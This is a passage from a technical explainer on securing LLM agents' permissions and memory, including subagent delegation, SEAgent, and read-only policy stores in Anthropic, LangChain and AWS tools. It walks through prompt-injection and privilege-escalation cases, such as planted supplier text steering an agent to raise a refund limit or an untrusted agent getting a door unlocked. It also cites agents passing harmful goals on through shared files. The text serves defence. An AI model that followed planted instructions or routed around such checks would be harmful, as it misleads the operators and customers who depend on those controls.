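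The intersection is too strict for some of the agent's work, because customers can't write to the shared notes or issue themselves refunds on the website. For refunds, the retailer can give each customer a narrow permission that works only through the agent, as the earlier Cedar rule does by allowing any logged-in user a refund of up to $200. For the notes, it can run the tool with the retailer's authority, just as Tymshare's compiler needed the company's authority to write statistics. The retailer should set each tool's authority in the runtime's configuration, so that the model can't choose the wider authority.

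How much the intersection restricts a call depends on who logs in. In Ana's session, a call can do only what Ana may do. If a manager who can read every order opens the session, U may be almost as large as O, so the intersection removes very little.

### Delegation to subagents

An agent may hand part of a task to a subagent, a second agent with its own instructions and conversation. This can recreate the confused deputy problem even if the first agent's access is correctly limited. Suppose Ana's agent can read only her orders, but it can send requests to an order-lookup subagent that uses the retailer's service account. The first agent requests Ben's order history, and the subagent returns it.

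To prevent this, the runtime has to carry Ana's identity into the subagent's calls and ensure that the subagent has no permissions its parent lacks. The runtime should compare their permissions when the parent delegates the task, and again if either's permissions change.

LangChain's agent framework gives a subagent its parent's file rules by default, but any rules a developer writes for the subagent replace the parent's rules entirely. Suppose the parent has a rule against writing to /policies/, and the developer gives a subagent one rule, against writing to /memories/. The developer probably meant to add a restriction, but the subagent has lost the ban on /policies/. The framework allows any file operation that matches no rule, so the subagent can now edit the refund policy. LangChain's own example of a read-only subagent avoids this problem by restating every limit the subagent needs.

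Shah and Kathrotia have the runtime compare the two sets of permissions at each delegation. The comparison needs no language model, and in their reference software the whole delegation step, including the log entry, took a median of 15 microseconds. They tested the software on 120 harmless runs and 120 runs with deliberate faults, 20 of which involved subagents that exceeded their permissions or mishandled untrusted content. The checks that used no model caught 91.7% of the faults, including all 20 involving subagents, and raised no false alarms. They missed only cases where a summary had dropped a user's instruction. Because Shah and Kathrotia wrote both the faults and the software that detected them, the results are stronger evidence that the comparison is fast than that it would catch the faults that occur in a real deployment.

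An agent that retries or delegates a task can also use one approval to carry out an action several times, as happened in work that Shah and Kathrotia cite. The remedy there was to keep a count of each approval's uses in permanent storage.

### SEAgent: rules for chains of agents

The subset rule works when one organisation sets every agent's permissions, but it helps less when a user installs an outside developer's agent that can message other agents. Ji, Wu and colleagues (2026) demonstrated the risk in a simulated home in *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems*. A web-search agent from an outside developer had no access to the door lock. It sent a message to a trusted agent that did, and the trusted agent unlocked the door.

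Their defence, SEAgent, is a form of mandatory access control, in which every program must follow a central policy that it can't change. SEAgent builds a graph of each round of work, from the user's request to the final answer. The nodes are users, agents, tools and databases, and the edges are the messages, calls and results that pass between them. Before a tool runs, SEAgent checks the path that led to the call against its rules.

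The rules rely on labels that someone assigns in advance. Each tool has labels for what it acts on, whether it reads, writes or executes, how sensitive the action is, and how private and trusted its results are. Databases have labels for privacy and trust, and agents have only a trust label. In the tests, OpenAI's o1 model labelled the tools for at least one benchmark, and people checked the labels.

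Each rule specifies a path, a condition on the labels, and whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. SEAgent tries the most specific rules first and applies the first that matches. If none matches, it allows the call. One rule refuses calls to any tool above low sensitivity if an unverified agent appears anywhere earlier on the path. In the simulated home, the path runs from the search agent through the lock agent to the unlocking tool. The search agent is unverified and the tool is highly sensitive, so SEAgent refuses the call even though the lock agent that made it is trusted.

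The evidence on confused deputies is limited to this kind of case study, because Ji and colleagues found no large benchmark for them. The attack success rates they report are for planted content. On AgentDojo, attacks succeeded in 39.1% of cases against an unprotected agent, 0.8% against a rival system, IsolateGPT, and none against SEAgent. SEAgent also reduced attack success to zero on a second benchmark, InjecAgent, where attacks through poisoned databases had succeeded in 50% to 80% of cases without protection.

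These zeros follow fairly directly from the rules. One rule refuses any moderately or highly sensitive write or execution once the agent has read untrusted outside content, even if that content is harmless. It could also stop an agent from paying a genuine bill that arrived by email. The AgentDojo results cover only attack success, so they don't show how much ordinary work the agent could still do.

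Ji and colleagues used API-Bank, a benchmark of everyday tool use, to measure how often SEAgent refuses legitimate tasks. When they put each task into a single request, it refused none that needed one or two tools and 5.1% of those that needed three or more. That 5.1% was two tasks, and in both the agent consulted Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. The team suggests labelling Wikipedia as trusted, which would prevent these refusals but would also let text that anyone can edit influence those actions.

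Multi-round tasks were harder for SEAgent, which clears the agent's context after each round and restores only the earlier entries that a model selects, along with a record of where they came from. With this memory component, average correctness on API-Bank was 68.3%, against 73.0% for the unprotected agent. On tasks with two tools, it fell from 74.4% to 50.0%. In a separate multi-agent test on mortgage tasks, success rose from 52.5% to 63.1%. That test used no labels or policy enforcement, so the gain isn't evidence that the security rules don't reduce task success.

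SEAgent as tested would not stop Ana from reading Ben's orders. Users appear in its graph, but its rules can refer only to agents, tools and databases. If Ana asked a trusted agent for Ben's orders and it called the order-lookup tool directly, the call would match none of the rules in the evaluation, so SEAgent would allow it by default. SEAgent keeps each user's conversation history separate, but Ben's orders are in the retailer's database. A retailer using SEAgent would still need to restrict the order tool to the logged-in customer's orders.

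### Trained rankings and enforced permissions

The retailer could also instruct the agent to discuss only the logged-in customer's orders. OpenAI trains its models to follow a developer's instructions over a user's when the two conflict. Anthropic's constitution, which describes the character and conduct it wants from Claude, also gives an operator's instructions more weight than a user's by default. A model that follows this training will refuse Ana's request for Ben's history, as a policy check would.

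Training makes that refusal likely, whereas a check blocks the call even if the model makes it. Christodorescu and colleagues describe a trained rule as a conditional, statistical guarantee whose reliability varies with the input and its context. They note that if a model made the right access decision 99% of the time, an attacker could exploit the remaining 1%.

OpenAI tested how closely six of its models follow the *Model Spec* in 596 short conversations (Guo and Wolfe, 2026, *Introducing Model Spec Evals*). Compliance ranged from 72% for GPT-4o to 89% for GPT-5 Thinking, which also graded all six models. The newer GPT-5.4 Thinking scored 87%. The test covered the whole document, including style and honesty, so the scores don't specifically measure whether models rank developers above users. The conversations were everyday text exchanges, without agents or deliberate attacks. Guo and Wolfe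 warn against reading much into the absolute scores.

Even if the model obeyed the ranking perfectly, the ranking wouldn't determine which user may read which order, because it places the operator above users but gives Ana and Ben the same rank. The retailer's instruction can state the restriction, but the model still has to get the logged-in user's identity from somewhere. If the retailer mistakenly instructed the model to show any order to anyone, an obedient model would request Ben's history for Ana, but a check with the right permissions would still refuse the request.

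The company that trains the model can also revise the ranking. OpenAI reorganised the *Model Spec* on 29 October 2026, and the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, found the chain of command fundamentally unchanged. However, Infobae's *ChatGPT ahora tiene su propio manual de ética y valores* (2026) reports that the instruction to control side effects now has user-level authority. It previously had root authority, which users and developers can't override. The practical effect may be small, but the retailer had no say in the change, whereas it does control the permissions in its own runtime.

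The revised document also prohibits the model from delegating work to get around restrictions. The 2025 version already required subagents to stay within the scope the user or developer had agreed to. It recommended recording that scope in structured fields, such as permitted tools and maximum cost, so that the platform could enforce it. When a runtime enforces those fields, part of the rule the model was trained to follow becomes a permission.

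Training still covers conduct that tool permissions can't control. If the model tells Ana in plain text that she is owed $600, the check can't block the statement because there is no tool call. It also can't stop the model from needlessly repeating Ana's address in a reply after reading it for a delivery. Nor can permissions make the model choose the most suitable of several allowed calls.

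## How writes to memory are restricted to the operator

A policy can reserve /policies/refunds.md for the retailer in two ways that are easy to confuse. A staff-session rule lets the agent write to the /policies folder only when a member of the retailer's staff is logged in. A code-only rule blocks all agent sessions from writing there, so only the retailer's own software can change the file.

Both rules block Ana, but they differ for a store manager. Suppose the manager asks the agent to compare two suppliers' terms, and text planted in one of their pages leads the model to try to raise the refund limit. The call comes from the manager's session with the manager's permissions, so the staff-session rule allows it. The code-only rule blocks it because it makes no exception for logged-in users. For the same reason, an error in identifying the user can't make the folder writable. The code-only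 rule is less convenient, since a manager can't ask the agent to correct a typo in the refund policy.

In most published designs for shared policy memory, only application code can write to the memory. LangChain says of its read-only policy folder that "only your application code controls what's in the file". In LangChain's hosted service, Managed Deep Agents, the developer's standing instructions are in a file called instructions.md, which LangChain says the agent never updates. Anthropic's *Built-in memory for Claude Managed Agents*, the launch post for memory in its hosting service, gives the example of a read-only store for the whole organisation and a writable store for each user.

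Amazon lets the operator choose which software gets access. According to AWS's *Fine-grained access control for Memory*, a Cedar rule can grant access only to callers that present a particular client identifier, which names a piece of software. The rule is code-only if that software is a deployment script, but if it is a chat agent for staff, planted text can still reach the folder through a manager's session.

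A code-only rule also has to keep scheduled jobs that use a language model out of /policies/. LangChain describes one such job, a consolidation agent that runs every few hours, reads recent conversations and merges the main facts into memory. This job doesn't count as the retailer's own code under the rule, because a language model chooses what it writes and the conversations it reads may contain injected content.

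### A separate folder for each user

Ana's sessions do need to write to Ana's folder. In LangChain's Deep Agents library, the agent asks to edit the same path, /memories/preferences.md, for every customer. The runtime sends every path under /memories/ to a database and calls a developer-written function that returns a namespace. The namespace determines which part of the database holds the file. If the function returns the logged-in user's identity, the path leads to Ana's file in her session and to Ben's in his, and no path under /memories/ gives Ana's session access to Ben's file.

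The protection depends on what the function reads. LangChain gives it the server's record of the authenticated user and a context object filled in by whoever starts the run. A user ID taken from the context is only as reliable as the program that put it there. LangChain's own example takes the organisation's ID for the policy folder from this context, so the application must stop callers from supplying another organisation's ID. If the developer provides no function, an older default gives all users of the same agent one shared storage area.

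The hosted service is stricter and provides personal memory only to a caller whom the deployment has authenticated as a person. A request with only an API key for LangSmith, LangChain's hosting platform, gets no personal memory because the key identifies a service. By default, the hosted service also withholds personal memory in Slack channels and group messages, where other people could see Ana's details.

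Anthropic's service has no namespace function. Anthropic's *Using agent memory* suggests one store for each end user. The operator's software specifies up to eight stores when it creates a session, and it must use Ana's login to choose her store. The service doesn't support adding a store to a running session, so a steered model can't attach Ben's.

AWS's *Access AgentCore Memory through a gateway* describes a default setup for Amazon's AgentCore Memory in which a retailer's backend, the server software behind its app, calls Memory directly for every customer. Memory can identify only the backend's account and can't verify which customer a request concerns, so the backend has to set the right `actorId`, a field that names the person a memory belongs to.

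Narrowing the backend's account doesn't solve this. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP01 Implement memory isolation and integrity controls* recommends limiting each agent's account to the namespaces it needs, but a support agent with 10,000 customers needs access to all of their namespaces. The limit would keep the support agent out of a warehouse agent's memory, but it could still access both Ana's and Ben's folders.

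AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports fine-grained access control* (2026) announced a way to move the check into the AgentCore gateway. The gateway verifies Ana's login token, works out which memory operation the request asks for, evaluates the Cedar rules and forwards the request if they allow it. A rule for saving part of a conversation might look like this:

```
permit (
  principal is AgentCore::OAuthUser,
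  action == AgentCore::Action::"memory___POST:/memories/{memoryId}/events",
  resource
)
when {
  context has input && context.input has actorId &&
  principal.hasTag("sub") &&
  context.input.actorId == principal.getTag("sub")
};
```

The `sub` claim in the login token identifies the user. If a request in Ana's session names Ben as the actor, its `actorId` doesn't match `sub`, and the gateway refuses the request because no other rule permits it. If a retailer uses its own customer numbers as `actorId` values, the comparison fails for every user. AWS suggests comparing `actorId` with a different claim that holds the customer number. It also advises running new rules first in a mode that logs decisions without enforcing them.

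The operator still has to block requests that bypass the gateway, which it can do with a rule on the memory that allows requests only from the gateway. When customers log in with tokens, the gateway calls Memory under its own account, so any existing rules in IAM, Amazon's general permission system, that name individual callers stop working.

The gateway rule covers the saved conversation, but a separate process creates the long-term memories. AWS's *Memory organization in AgentCore Memory* describes how a "strategy" extracts facts or preferences from saved conversations and stores them in a namespace that the operator chose in advance. If the namespace is /support-agent/{actorId}/preferences/, the service fills in Ana's identifier and saves the memories in her part of the store. Without {actorId}, every customer's extracted memories would be stored together, and something Ana said could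 appear in Ben's session even though each saved conversation had passed the check. The final slash also matters, because a search for names that begin with /actors/Ana would also match Anabel's.

### Keeping policy memory read-only

An Anthropic memory store appears to the agent as a directory of files. The operator attaches it with `read_write` access (the default) or `read_only` access. The filesystem rejects any write to a read-only store, whether the agent uses a file-editing tool or a shell command. The retailer would attach its policy store as read-only and Ana's store as read-write.

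The default makes this easy to miss. Anthropic has warned that an agent that processes untrusted input is exposed to memory poisoning if its store is writable. It advises `read_only` for any store the agent doesn't need to change. An operator that runs the agent on its own machines should also test the setting there, because in that setup a worker program downloads a copy of the store to the directory and keeps the two in sync.

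LangChain's Deep Agents uses path rules instead. Each rule names the operations it covers, the paths and a mode. For the retailer, one rule is enough:

```
FilesystemPermission(
    operations=["write"],
    paths=["/policies/**"],
    mode="deny",
)
```

The runtime checks the rule before it contacts the storage layer and refuses the call if the path matches. LangChain's example of read-only memory also blocks writes to /memories/**, which would stop the agent from saving Ana's preferences, so the retailer leaves that path out. The library allows any call that no rule matches, so a mistake such as writing /policy/** in the rule would leave the refund file writable. The rules apply only to the built-in file tools.

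A developer can instead wrap the storage layer in custom code that runs before each write. This code can inspect a write's content as well as its path, and it can cover tools the developer has added. For Ana's folder, the retailer might accept only a few fixed delivery options, refuse long passages of free text and log every change. The AgentCore gateway has a similar feature called an interceptor.

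AWS's *Secure agent memory and state* recommends that operators validate every route into memory, including tool outputs, messages between agents and consolidation jobs. It lists checking only at the public entry point as a common fault, because this misses content that originates inside the agent system. A content check limits what a bad write can contain, but it can't verify that Ana chose a given delivery option, because the option is valid whether or not she chose it.

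### How the operator changes the policy

Because the agent cannot write to this memory, the retailer has to do so itself. Anthropic provides a programming interface and a web console through which an operator can fill a store before any session runs and edit it later. A script that updates a file can include a hash, a short fingerprint of the text it last read. If the file has changed since then, the hashes differ and the update fails, so the script has to read the new version and try again. In LangChain's framework, the application writes the policy file directly into the organisation's namespace.

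Amazon's equivalent is an operation that creates up to 100 long-term records in one request. According to AWS's *BatchCreateMemoryRecords*, the caller supplies the content and namespaces of each record. Cedar rules can't govern this operation, because the policy engine can't evaluate the records in a request one by one. IAM can allow or deny the operation as a whole, and AWS's list of permissions also includes the namespace as a possible condition. The retailer should therefore give the permission to the deployment script's account but not to the backend that serves customers.

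AWS announced a newer operation, IngestData, in *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Memory now supports direct ingestion to long-term memory* (2026). It extracts long-term memories from submitted content without first saving that content as part of a conversation. It also isn't among the 12 operations that AWS lists as open to Cedar rules.

In all three products, whoever holds the operator's credential can bypass the restrictions on the agent. If the retailer left that credential in a file the agent can read, a steered model might be able to use it. The script also needs a trustworthy source for the text it publishes. If it copied the shared notes into /policies/ every night, it would also copy any injected content, even though no agent session wrote to the folder.

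The table compares the three products.

| | Anthropic Managed Agents | LangChain Deep Agents | Amazon AgentCore Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default access | The agent can read and write every attached store | The agent can read and write memory files | The backend's account determines access, and Memory can't verify the end user |
| Separating users | The operator's software attaches one store per user | A function chooses the namespace, ideally from the login record | The backend sets the actor and namespace, or the gateway checks them against the login token |
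| Read-only policy memory | The filesystem rejects writes to a `read_only` store | A path rule refuses calls to the built-in file tools | The agent's account has no write permission, and no strategy saves to the policy namespace |
| How the operator writes | Programming interface or web console | Application code | BatchCreateMemoryRecords |
| History | A version of each change that nobody can edit, normally kept for 30 days | A commit for each write, if the operator uses the Context Hub backend | The service marks outdated records as invalid and keeps them |

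Strands, a toolkit for building agents, can use AgentCore Memory as its store. In Strands Agents' *AgentCore Memory Store*, access is read-only unless the developer sets `writable` to true. However, this setting only controls whether the toolkit submits the conversation for extraction, and the strategies determine where the extracted memories go. If the developer marks one namespace as writable and leaves another unmarked, a strategy that saves to the unmarked one could still add records to it.

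### Five attempted writes

Suppose the retailer gives each customer a separate namespace, refuses all agent writes under /policies/ and runs a deployment script with its own credential.

| Attempt | What the system examines | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Ana asks the agent to remember that parcels should go to her neighbour | Ana's session, write to Ana's folder | allow |
| Ana asks the agent to raise the refund limit to $600 | Ana's session, write to /policies/refunds.md | refuse |
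| A supplier's page leads the agent to try the same change | Ana's session, write to /policies/refunds.md | refuse |
| The deployment script raises the limit to $300 | the script's credential, write through the operator's interface | allow |
| A supplier's page leads the agent to save a false delivery preference for Ana | Ana's session, write to Ana's folder | allow |

The check lets Ana's session save the delivery preference because a customer's session may write to that customer's own folder, and the runtime identifies her from her login. If the model mistakenly tried to write to Ben's folder, it would have no path to it.

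The check refuses Ana's request to raise the limit because no agent session may write under /policies/. A write prompted by the supplier's page fails for the same reason. The check doesn't have to recognise planted text or determine who first suggested the change, so it would refuse the call even if the model followed the text completely.

The script's change goes through because the script has permission to use the operator's interface, which the agent can't call. But the retailer also has to change the Cedar rule that enforces the limit. If it updated only the file, the agent would offer Ana $300 and the gateway would refuse the refund. An agent that had already read the old file might keep quoting $200 until it read the file again or Ana started a new session.

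The false preference passes the check because it matches Ana's real one in everything the check examines. Both come from her session, are saved to her folder, and could be sensible delivery instructions.

### What the agent can no longer pass on

Suppose a dozen customers report that a new kettle won't switch on, and the agent discovers that packing tape is holding the switch. It can record this in each of their folders, but if it can't write to shared memory, it won't have that information when another customer reports the same problem the next morning. It then has to diagnose the fault again or send a replacement the customer doesn't need.

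Anthropic's launch post includes customers' claims about what they gained from agents that write memories. Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, credits memory with 97% fewer first-pass errors, 27% lower cost and 34% less delay. Wisedocs, which uses agents to verify documents, reports that verification became 30% faster once its agents could remember recurring problems. The post doesn't describe how anyone measured these effects. It also doesn't compare agents that write shared memory with agents that read notes prepared by staff, so it's unclear how much of the gain operators would lose under a code-only rule.

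Managed Deep Agents, by contrast, lets an operator switch on a layer of "agent memory" that everyone who uses the agent shares. LangChain suggests it for knowledge such as how to escalate a support case or which research sources a team trusts. Every caller can influence this layer, so LangChain tells operators to treat it as untrusted and never to let its content grant authority, change tool permissions or bypass approvals. The layer can also leak private details. The runtime instructs the agent not to save them there, but LangChain concedes that "nothing enforces it". If the agent has no personal memory for Ana, it can save a note about her address only in the shared layer.

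AWS's guidance objects to memory sharing that nobody has deliberately designed, but accepts legitimate cases such as a product knowledge base for all support agents. The retailer could follow this by keeping product knowledge in the shared notes and refund rules in /policies/. The note about the tape could then reach Ben, although a false note could reach him in the same way.

### Proposing and publishing

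The retailer could use the path rules described above to build a staged design, in which the agent can propose notes but not publish them. The agent writes the note about the tape to a folder called /proposals/, which no customer's session can read. An employee checks the note against the maker's instructions and, if it is correct, a script copies it to a read-only folder that every session can read. The agent's discovery reaches Ben a day late, but a false note affects nobody unless the employee approves it.

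The read restriction on /proposals/ is essential because, if other sessions could open the folder, the agent might act on an entry before anyone had reviewed it. LangChain's rules can deny reads as well as writes. Its software can also pause an individual write to shared memory until a person approves it, so the decision is made during a conversation.

Anthropic's *Dreams* describes dreaming, a process for revising an agent's memory that is available as a research preview. Each job takes an existing memory store and the transcripts of up to 100 sessions. A model merges duplicates, replaces outdated or contradicted entries, and adds patterns it finds in the transcripts. The job writes the result to a separate store and never changes the original. The operator can then inspect the new store and either attach it to future sessions or delete it.

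The retailer could run a weekly job that reads the shared notes and the week's conversations about kettles. An employee would compare the output store with the original, correct individual entries and attach the result to new sessions as a read-only store. Sessions already in progress would continue to use the old store. If the job fails or someone cancels it, the output store keeps whatever the model had written, so the retailer's software should check that the job has finished before it offers the store for publication.

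The review can be demanding because a dream may reorganise a whole store, and a store can hold 10,000 entries. A false claim from one transcript may also look more credible once a model has merged it with accurate entries from other transcripts. The reviewer can open the record of the dreaming session to see what the job read and wrote, but must already suspect an entry to know to check it.

Operators can also skip the review. Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026) says dreaming can update memory automatically or let people review the changes first. If the retailer's software attached each new store as soon as the job finished, injected content in one customer's conversation could reach all other customers' conversations without anyone reading it.

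### Version history and recovery

A bad entry will eventually get through, and a version history helps the retailer find and undo it. In Anthropic's memory stores, every change creates a version that nobody can edit. If an agent made the change, the version records which session it came from. Suppose an employee finds an instruction in the shared notes to replace every kettle without asking questions. The employee can use the history to find the session that added it, check that session's log of tool calls to see which pages the agent had read, and look for other changes from the same session.

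The log can also help find the sessions that the bad line may have influenced, because the agent reads these stores with ordinary tools and each read leaves an entry. But Managed Deep Agents loads its main memory file into every model call without a tool call. If the bad line were in that file, the retailer would have to assume that it had reached the model in every later session using that memory.

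Anthropic has no command for restoring an old version. The operator instead retrieves the last good text and writes it back, which creates a new version and leaves the bad one in the history. If the bad version contains private information, the operator can erase its text and keep the record of who made the change and when. The current version can't be erased this way, so the operator has to write the replacement first. The operator could also archive a badly damaged store, which permanently makes it read-only and prevents new sessions from using it.

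Anthropic keeps versions for 30 days, and it keeps the recent versions of a live entry for longer. Suppose injected content alters a note on 3 March and nobody notices until 20 April. The clean version is probably still available if the note has changed only once since 3 March, but it may be gone if the agent has edited the note several times a day. Poisoned entries can lie unused for weeks, so the retailer should export the history regularly and keep its own copies.

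If the operator stores memory files in LangChain's Context Hub service, LangChain's framework can save each write as a commit, an entry in a running history. In LangChain's ordinary store, when two sessions edit the same file at once, the later write can replace the earlier one. During consolidation, AgentCore Memory marks outdated records as invalid instead of deleting them, so an investigator can reconstruct the sequence of changes.

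AWS points out that this history won't reveal a record that someone altered outside the normal process. For sensitive records, it recommends an HMAC, a code computed from the content and a secret key. The software stores the code with the record and recomputes it at each read, and a mismatch shows that the content has changed. This would detect a direct edit to the database but not the false delivery preference, because the software would have computed a valid code for that preference when the agent saved it.

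Restoring one file also doesn't correct other memories or recover any kettles the retailer sent out in the meantime. If a consolidation job has already used the bad line to write a skill for handling kettle complaints, the skill remains. As the experiment by Shang and colleagues suggests, the retailer would have to trace and correct such derived entries too.

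## Memory writes that the policy check does not see

A nightly job that merges customers' conversations into the shared notes can add a line to those notes without a tool call from any customer's session. If the retailer checks only those sessions' tool calls, the line bypasses the check, and better rules wouldn't catch it.

This arrangement violates the principle of complete mediation, which Saltzer and Schroeder set out in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975): "Every access to every object must be checked for authority." The principle covers initialisation, recovery, shutdown and maintenance as well as normal operation. For the retailer, that includes filling a new memory store, restoring a backup and merging duplicate notes.

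Complete mediation also requires a foolproof way to identify the source of every request. If a system caches earlier decisions to save time, it has to update them when permissions change. For example, if a manager loses her role at noon, the runtime must not keep using the access it approved for her that morning.

Saltzer and Schroeder offered their design principles as warnings rather than absolute rules. An unchecked route into memory is therefore a reason to review the design, though another safeguard may cover the route.

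### Four ways an agent's memory gets written

*From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory* (Dash, Ge and colleagues, 2026) identifies four channels through which agents write long-term memory, and describes each by what starts a write and what determines its content. The study examined OpenClaw, an open-source personal assistant, and Hermes, an agent developed by Nous Research.

In the simplest channel, the agent follows an explicit instruction to remember something, such as Ana's request to send parcels to her neighbour. The instruction triggers the write and determines its content. A model may also follow an instruction in a web page or email. The agent normally saves the memory through a tool call, so the check receives the path and the text. Nous Research warns that small models often confirm a save without making the call, in which case they have stored nothing. An employee has to open the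 file to know what the agent saved.

Many agents also have a standing instruction to save whatever seems relevant. If Ana mentions that she is moving house next month, the agent may record it even though she never asked it to. Any incoming text can trigger such a write, and the model judges what to keep. The agent usually makes a tool call here too, but the policy check has no user request to compare it with. A rule that held every unrequested write for approval would hold all of these.

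Automatic summarization starts when a conversation nears the model's length limit or the session ends. The runtime has a model condense the history, and the summary determines what goes into memory. The timing depends partly on how much the agent reads, so Ana may not know that a write is about to happen.

Some agents also save the steps of a finished task as a reusable skill. For example, an agent might save its diagnostic steps after working out that packing tape is holding a kettle's switch. It does this without being asked, when it recognises a new workflow, a recovery from an error, a correction by the user or a successful result. Hermes has this channel, but the version of OpenClaw that Dash and colleagues tested does not. If Ana had asked the agent to save the steps, they would count the write as an explicit instruction, even though the resulting file might be identical.

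| Channel | What starts the write | Who or what decides the content | Tool call? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explicit instruction | A request to remember something | The instruction | Normally |
| Standing instruction | Any content the agent reads | The model, under a general instruction | Normally, with no matching user request |
| Automatic summary | A length limit or the end of a session | The summarising prompt and the model | Depends on the product |
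| Finished task to procedure | The agent's recognition of a reusable workflow | The model | Depends on the product |

Dash and colleagues describe each channel as having a trigger and a function that takes the agent's context and returns 1 to write or 0 not to. A policy check would test the write after the function returns 1 and before anything is stored. They report that agents typically have no such check, and that when an agent creates a skill, nothing inspects the file before the agent saves it.

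### Summaries of long sessions

OpenClaw shortens a long conversation by compaction, which replaces earlier messages with a summary. According to OpenClaw's *Silent turns and the memory flush*, the runtime first tells the agent to write lasting notes to disk, so that compaction can't erase important details. With a model that can read 32,768 tokens at once, this step starts at 20,576 tokens by default, and compaction becomes compulsory at 24,576 or later.

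The user does not see this extra turn. It runs on a private copy of the conversation, and its prompts and replies never enter the original transcript. The notes it saves remain, but an employee who read only Ana's transcript would find no sign of the write. The policy check covers the write only if the runtime also sends the hidden turn's calls through it. The operator can also assign a different model to this turn, so tests of what the main model saves may not apply.

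Amazon's AgentCore Memory extracts long-term memories from a saved conversation after the gateway has approved it. AWS's *AGENTSEC01-BP02 Validate and sanitize memory inputs* therefore recommends screening content before the application saves the conversation and again before consolidation. Ambiguous content can go into a queue for human review, along with its session, time and source.

Lin and colleagues point out that a summariser with full authorisation can also turn a user's tentative claim into an apparent fact. They cite an experiment by Mao and colleagues in which a user made a claim in one session and the researchers tested the agent in a new one. The stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and agents relied on the claim less after the researchers edited the notes. If Ana says that the kettle may have been recalled, the summariser might record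 that it was. Checking who may save the conversation doesn't prevent this, because Ana had permission to speak and the summariser had permission to write.

### Background consolidation

Consolidation can combine material from many sessions, while a session summary covers only one. LangChain's sample consolidation agent runs every six hours and reads one user's recent conversations.

LangChain also shows how to search conversations across a whole organisation, and a retailer might run a job that does this to collect product knowledge for the shared notes. Ana's session can't write to those notes. But if she says that the maker replaces every kettle without asking questions, the job may read her statement and save it there. The check allows the write because the job has permission, even though the text came from Ana.

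This is Hardy's confused deputy problem with a delay of several hours. Saltzer and Schroeder advised designers to minimise the mechanisms that users share, because each one could let information pass between users. Dash and colleagues excluded systems in which several users share a memory store, so their measurements are of little help in estimating how often this happens.

The consolidation job may also run without the main agent's restrictions. LangChain's path rules apply only to the agent they were written for, and the sample consolidation agent has none. A developer who protects /policies/ in the support agent and then copies the sample still has to write the same rule for the consolidation agent.

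OpenClaw's consolidation job updates the main memory file without making a tool call, so a policy check on tool calls does not cover the update. OpenClaw's *Dreaming* describes the job, which runs at 3 a.m. by default and ranks possible memories from daily notes and past conversations. A model with no tools decides which candidates to add, merge with existing entries or use as replacements. Ordinary code, called the memory writer, then applies those decisions to the file.

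The writer has its own safeguards, but none of them applies the operator's rules for tool calls. It excludes candidates marked as coming from untrusted sources before the model receives them. It rejects a rewrite that would remove more than a quarter of the earlier entries, a default limit that the operator can change. It also saves the old file before changing it.

When several agents share an installation, the operator chooses one to own the job. According to OpenClaw, this choice doesn't limit the job to that agent's memory.

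An upgrade can change how the job behaves. An earlier edition of OpenClaw's *Dreaming* stated that the job was off by default, that it added entries to the end of the main file, and that OpenClaw first removed sensitive content from transcripts. According to the current edition, the job is on by default, it can also merge and replace entries, and OpenClaw doesn't mask secrets in transcripts. An operator who reviewed the earlier version and upgraded without another review would be wrong about what the job reads and writes.

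Nous Research's *Curator* describes a maintenance job for skills in Hermes. Ordinary code, with no model involved, archives skills unused for 90 days. A separate agent then reviews the rest. This agent edits skills through a dedicated tool, `skill_manage`, but archives them through the terminal. A rule attached only to `skill_manage` would therefore cover the agent's edits but miss its archiving. Archiving is worth checking too, because losing a safety procedure may change an agent's behavior as much as gaining a bad procedure.

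### Gaps the documentation states

According to LangChain, its path rules cover six built-in tools. Four list, read or search files, and the other two write or edit them. The rules don't cover tools that a developer adds or connects through MCP, a common protocol for linking agents to outside services. They also don't apply to a sandbox, an isolated workspace where the agent can run shell commands, because a command can change a file without using the editing tool.

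If the agent's default storage is a sandbox, LangChain's software accepts rules only for folders kept in separate storage. The retailer could keep /policies/ in a database so that a rule can protect it. A rule for a folder inside the sandbox causes an error, so the developer learns at once that it can't work. A custom tool is easier to overlook because the rules still load and still work for the built-in tools.

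AWS's policy feature covers only the traffic that passes through an AgentCore gateway, and AWS acknowledges that some agents write to memory directly from their own code. AWS suggests that developers validate the content in that code before saving it, which is simpler but gives up the separation the gateway provides.

Other settings sound broader than they are. Hermes's `write_approval` option holds memory writes for review, but Nous Research describes it as applying to writes made outside the interactive command line. OpenClaw's memory admission policy keeps chosen conversations out of automatic collection, but OpenClaw warns that it doesn't prevent direct writes to the memory files.

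A data store can serve as memory even if it isn't labelled as memory. Lin and colleagues cite work by Das and colleagues, who gave agents harmful goals through system prompts. When the researchers disabled the dedicated memory tool, some of the agents passed those goals to later agents through shared files. The retailer therefore has to treat as memory any file that later sessions read, whichever tool created it.

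### Where to place the check

An operator can enforce a rule at the tool, at the storage layer or in the operating system. A check at the tool receives the function's name, its arguments and the user's session, so it can apply a rule about Ana's folder or the size of a refund. It does not run when a background process writes to memory without a tool call. When a tool runs shell commands, the check receives the text of the command, but it may be hard to tell from that text which files will change.

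The storage layer is the software that reads from and writes to the memory store. It handles every write, including those from custom tools and nightly jobs. It receives the content of each write and the credential of the program that sent it. If one service account writes for all 10,000 customers, that credential doesn't show whether a write came from Ana's request or Ben's. The storage layer also has no record of why the agent made the write unless the runtime supplies one.

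The runtime can pass the user's identity down to the database. HKU SPACE's *Secure AI agents with Policy and Lambda interceptors in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore gateway* (2026) describes an AWS design for reading business data. Software at the gateway exchanges the user's login token for one restricted to that user's organisation. A policy engine checks the tool call, and the data service then queries the database with the restricted credentials. The database limits the rows and columns each person can read. The retailer could use the same approach for writes, so that a request from Ana's session couldn't change Ben's memory even if the check at the tool failed.

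A nightly job has no login to pass down. The retailer could run it separately for each customer, using a credential that gives access only to that customer's folder. This would stop one customer's text from reaching another's memory, but the job could no longer combine what several customers reported about the same kettle.

The operating system can control writes to local files by any program, including shell commands. Its rules are based on accounts, processes and file paths, so it usually can't distinguish two customers whose sessions run under the same account. It also can't apply a file rule to a database on another machine. Its controls can be blunt. For instance, OpenClaw skips its hidden note-taking turn entirely if the session's workspace is read-only.

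| Place | What it covers | Information it has | What it may lack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool or gateway | Calls routed through the check | User's session, tool and arguments | Writes without a tool call, effects of shell commands |
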